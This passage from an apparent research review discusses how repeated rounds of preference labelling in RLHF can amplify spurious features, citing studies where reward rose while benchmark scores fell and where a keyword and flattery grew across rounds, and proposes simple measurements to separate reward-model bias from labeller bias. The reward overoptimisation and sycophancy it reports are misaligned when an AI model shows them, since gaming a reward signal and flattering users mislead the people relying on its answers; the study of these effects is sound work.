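Kim and colleagues also checked for such faults with four standard benchmarks and found no consistent sign of them, but their figures look less reassuring. After two rounds, the policy beat the one trained on the original data 58.6% of the time according to the reward model, but it scored lower on all four benchmarks. Its score fell from 76.2% to 68.6% for following precise instructions and from 80.5% to 77.0% on school mathematics. Training can erode skills for other reasons, but rising reward alongside falling performance is also typical of overoptimisation.

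In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) followed one feature, a keyword that accompanied better answers, through five rounds of relabelling by GPT-4.1. Use of the keyword grew rapidly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, when answer quality also improved more slowly.

| Study | Who labelled during training | What the study measured |
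|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | People | Overall preference |
| Wolf and colleagues | A large reward model | Overall score from the same model |
| Zhang and colleagues | A biased reward model that never changed | Use of bold text and lists |
| Kim and colleagues | A reward model that never changed | Win rate according to the same model, and benchmarks |
| Gauthier and colleagues | A small language model | Win rate according to another model |
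| Hahm and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Use of a keyword, and win rate |

Only Ziegler and colleagues used human labels, and they did not track a spurious feature. No study from 2026 appears to have tracked length, formatting or flattery through successive rounds of human labelling.

A simulated labeller is a poor substitute for human ones when the bias comes from people. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* attributes flattery to people's preferences rather than to the reward model's failure to learn them. If so, more rounds of the same labels would teach the reward model to favour flattery more accurately. The user ratings behind the GPT-4o update may have had a similar effect.

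Adding the missing measurements to an existing labelling programme would take little extra work. Besides counting features in each round, developers could ask labellers to judge a few pairs that differ only in length, formatting or agreement with a false claim, and score the same pairs with the reward model. If the reward model scores longer answers higher but the labellers do not prefer them, more labels should help, whereas if the labellers also prefer them, the problem comes from the labels.
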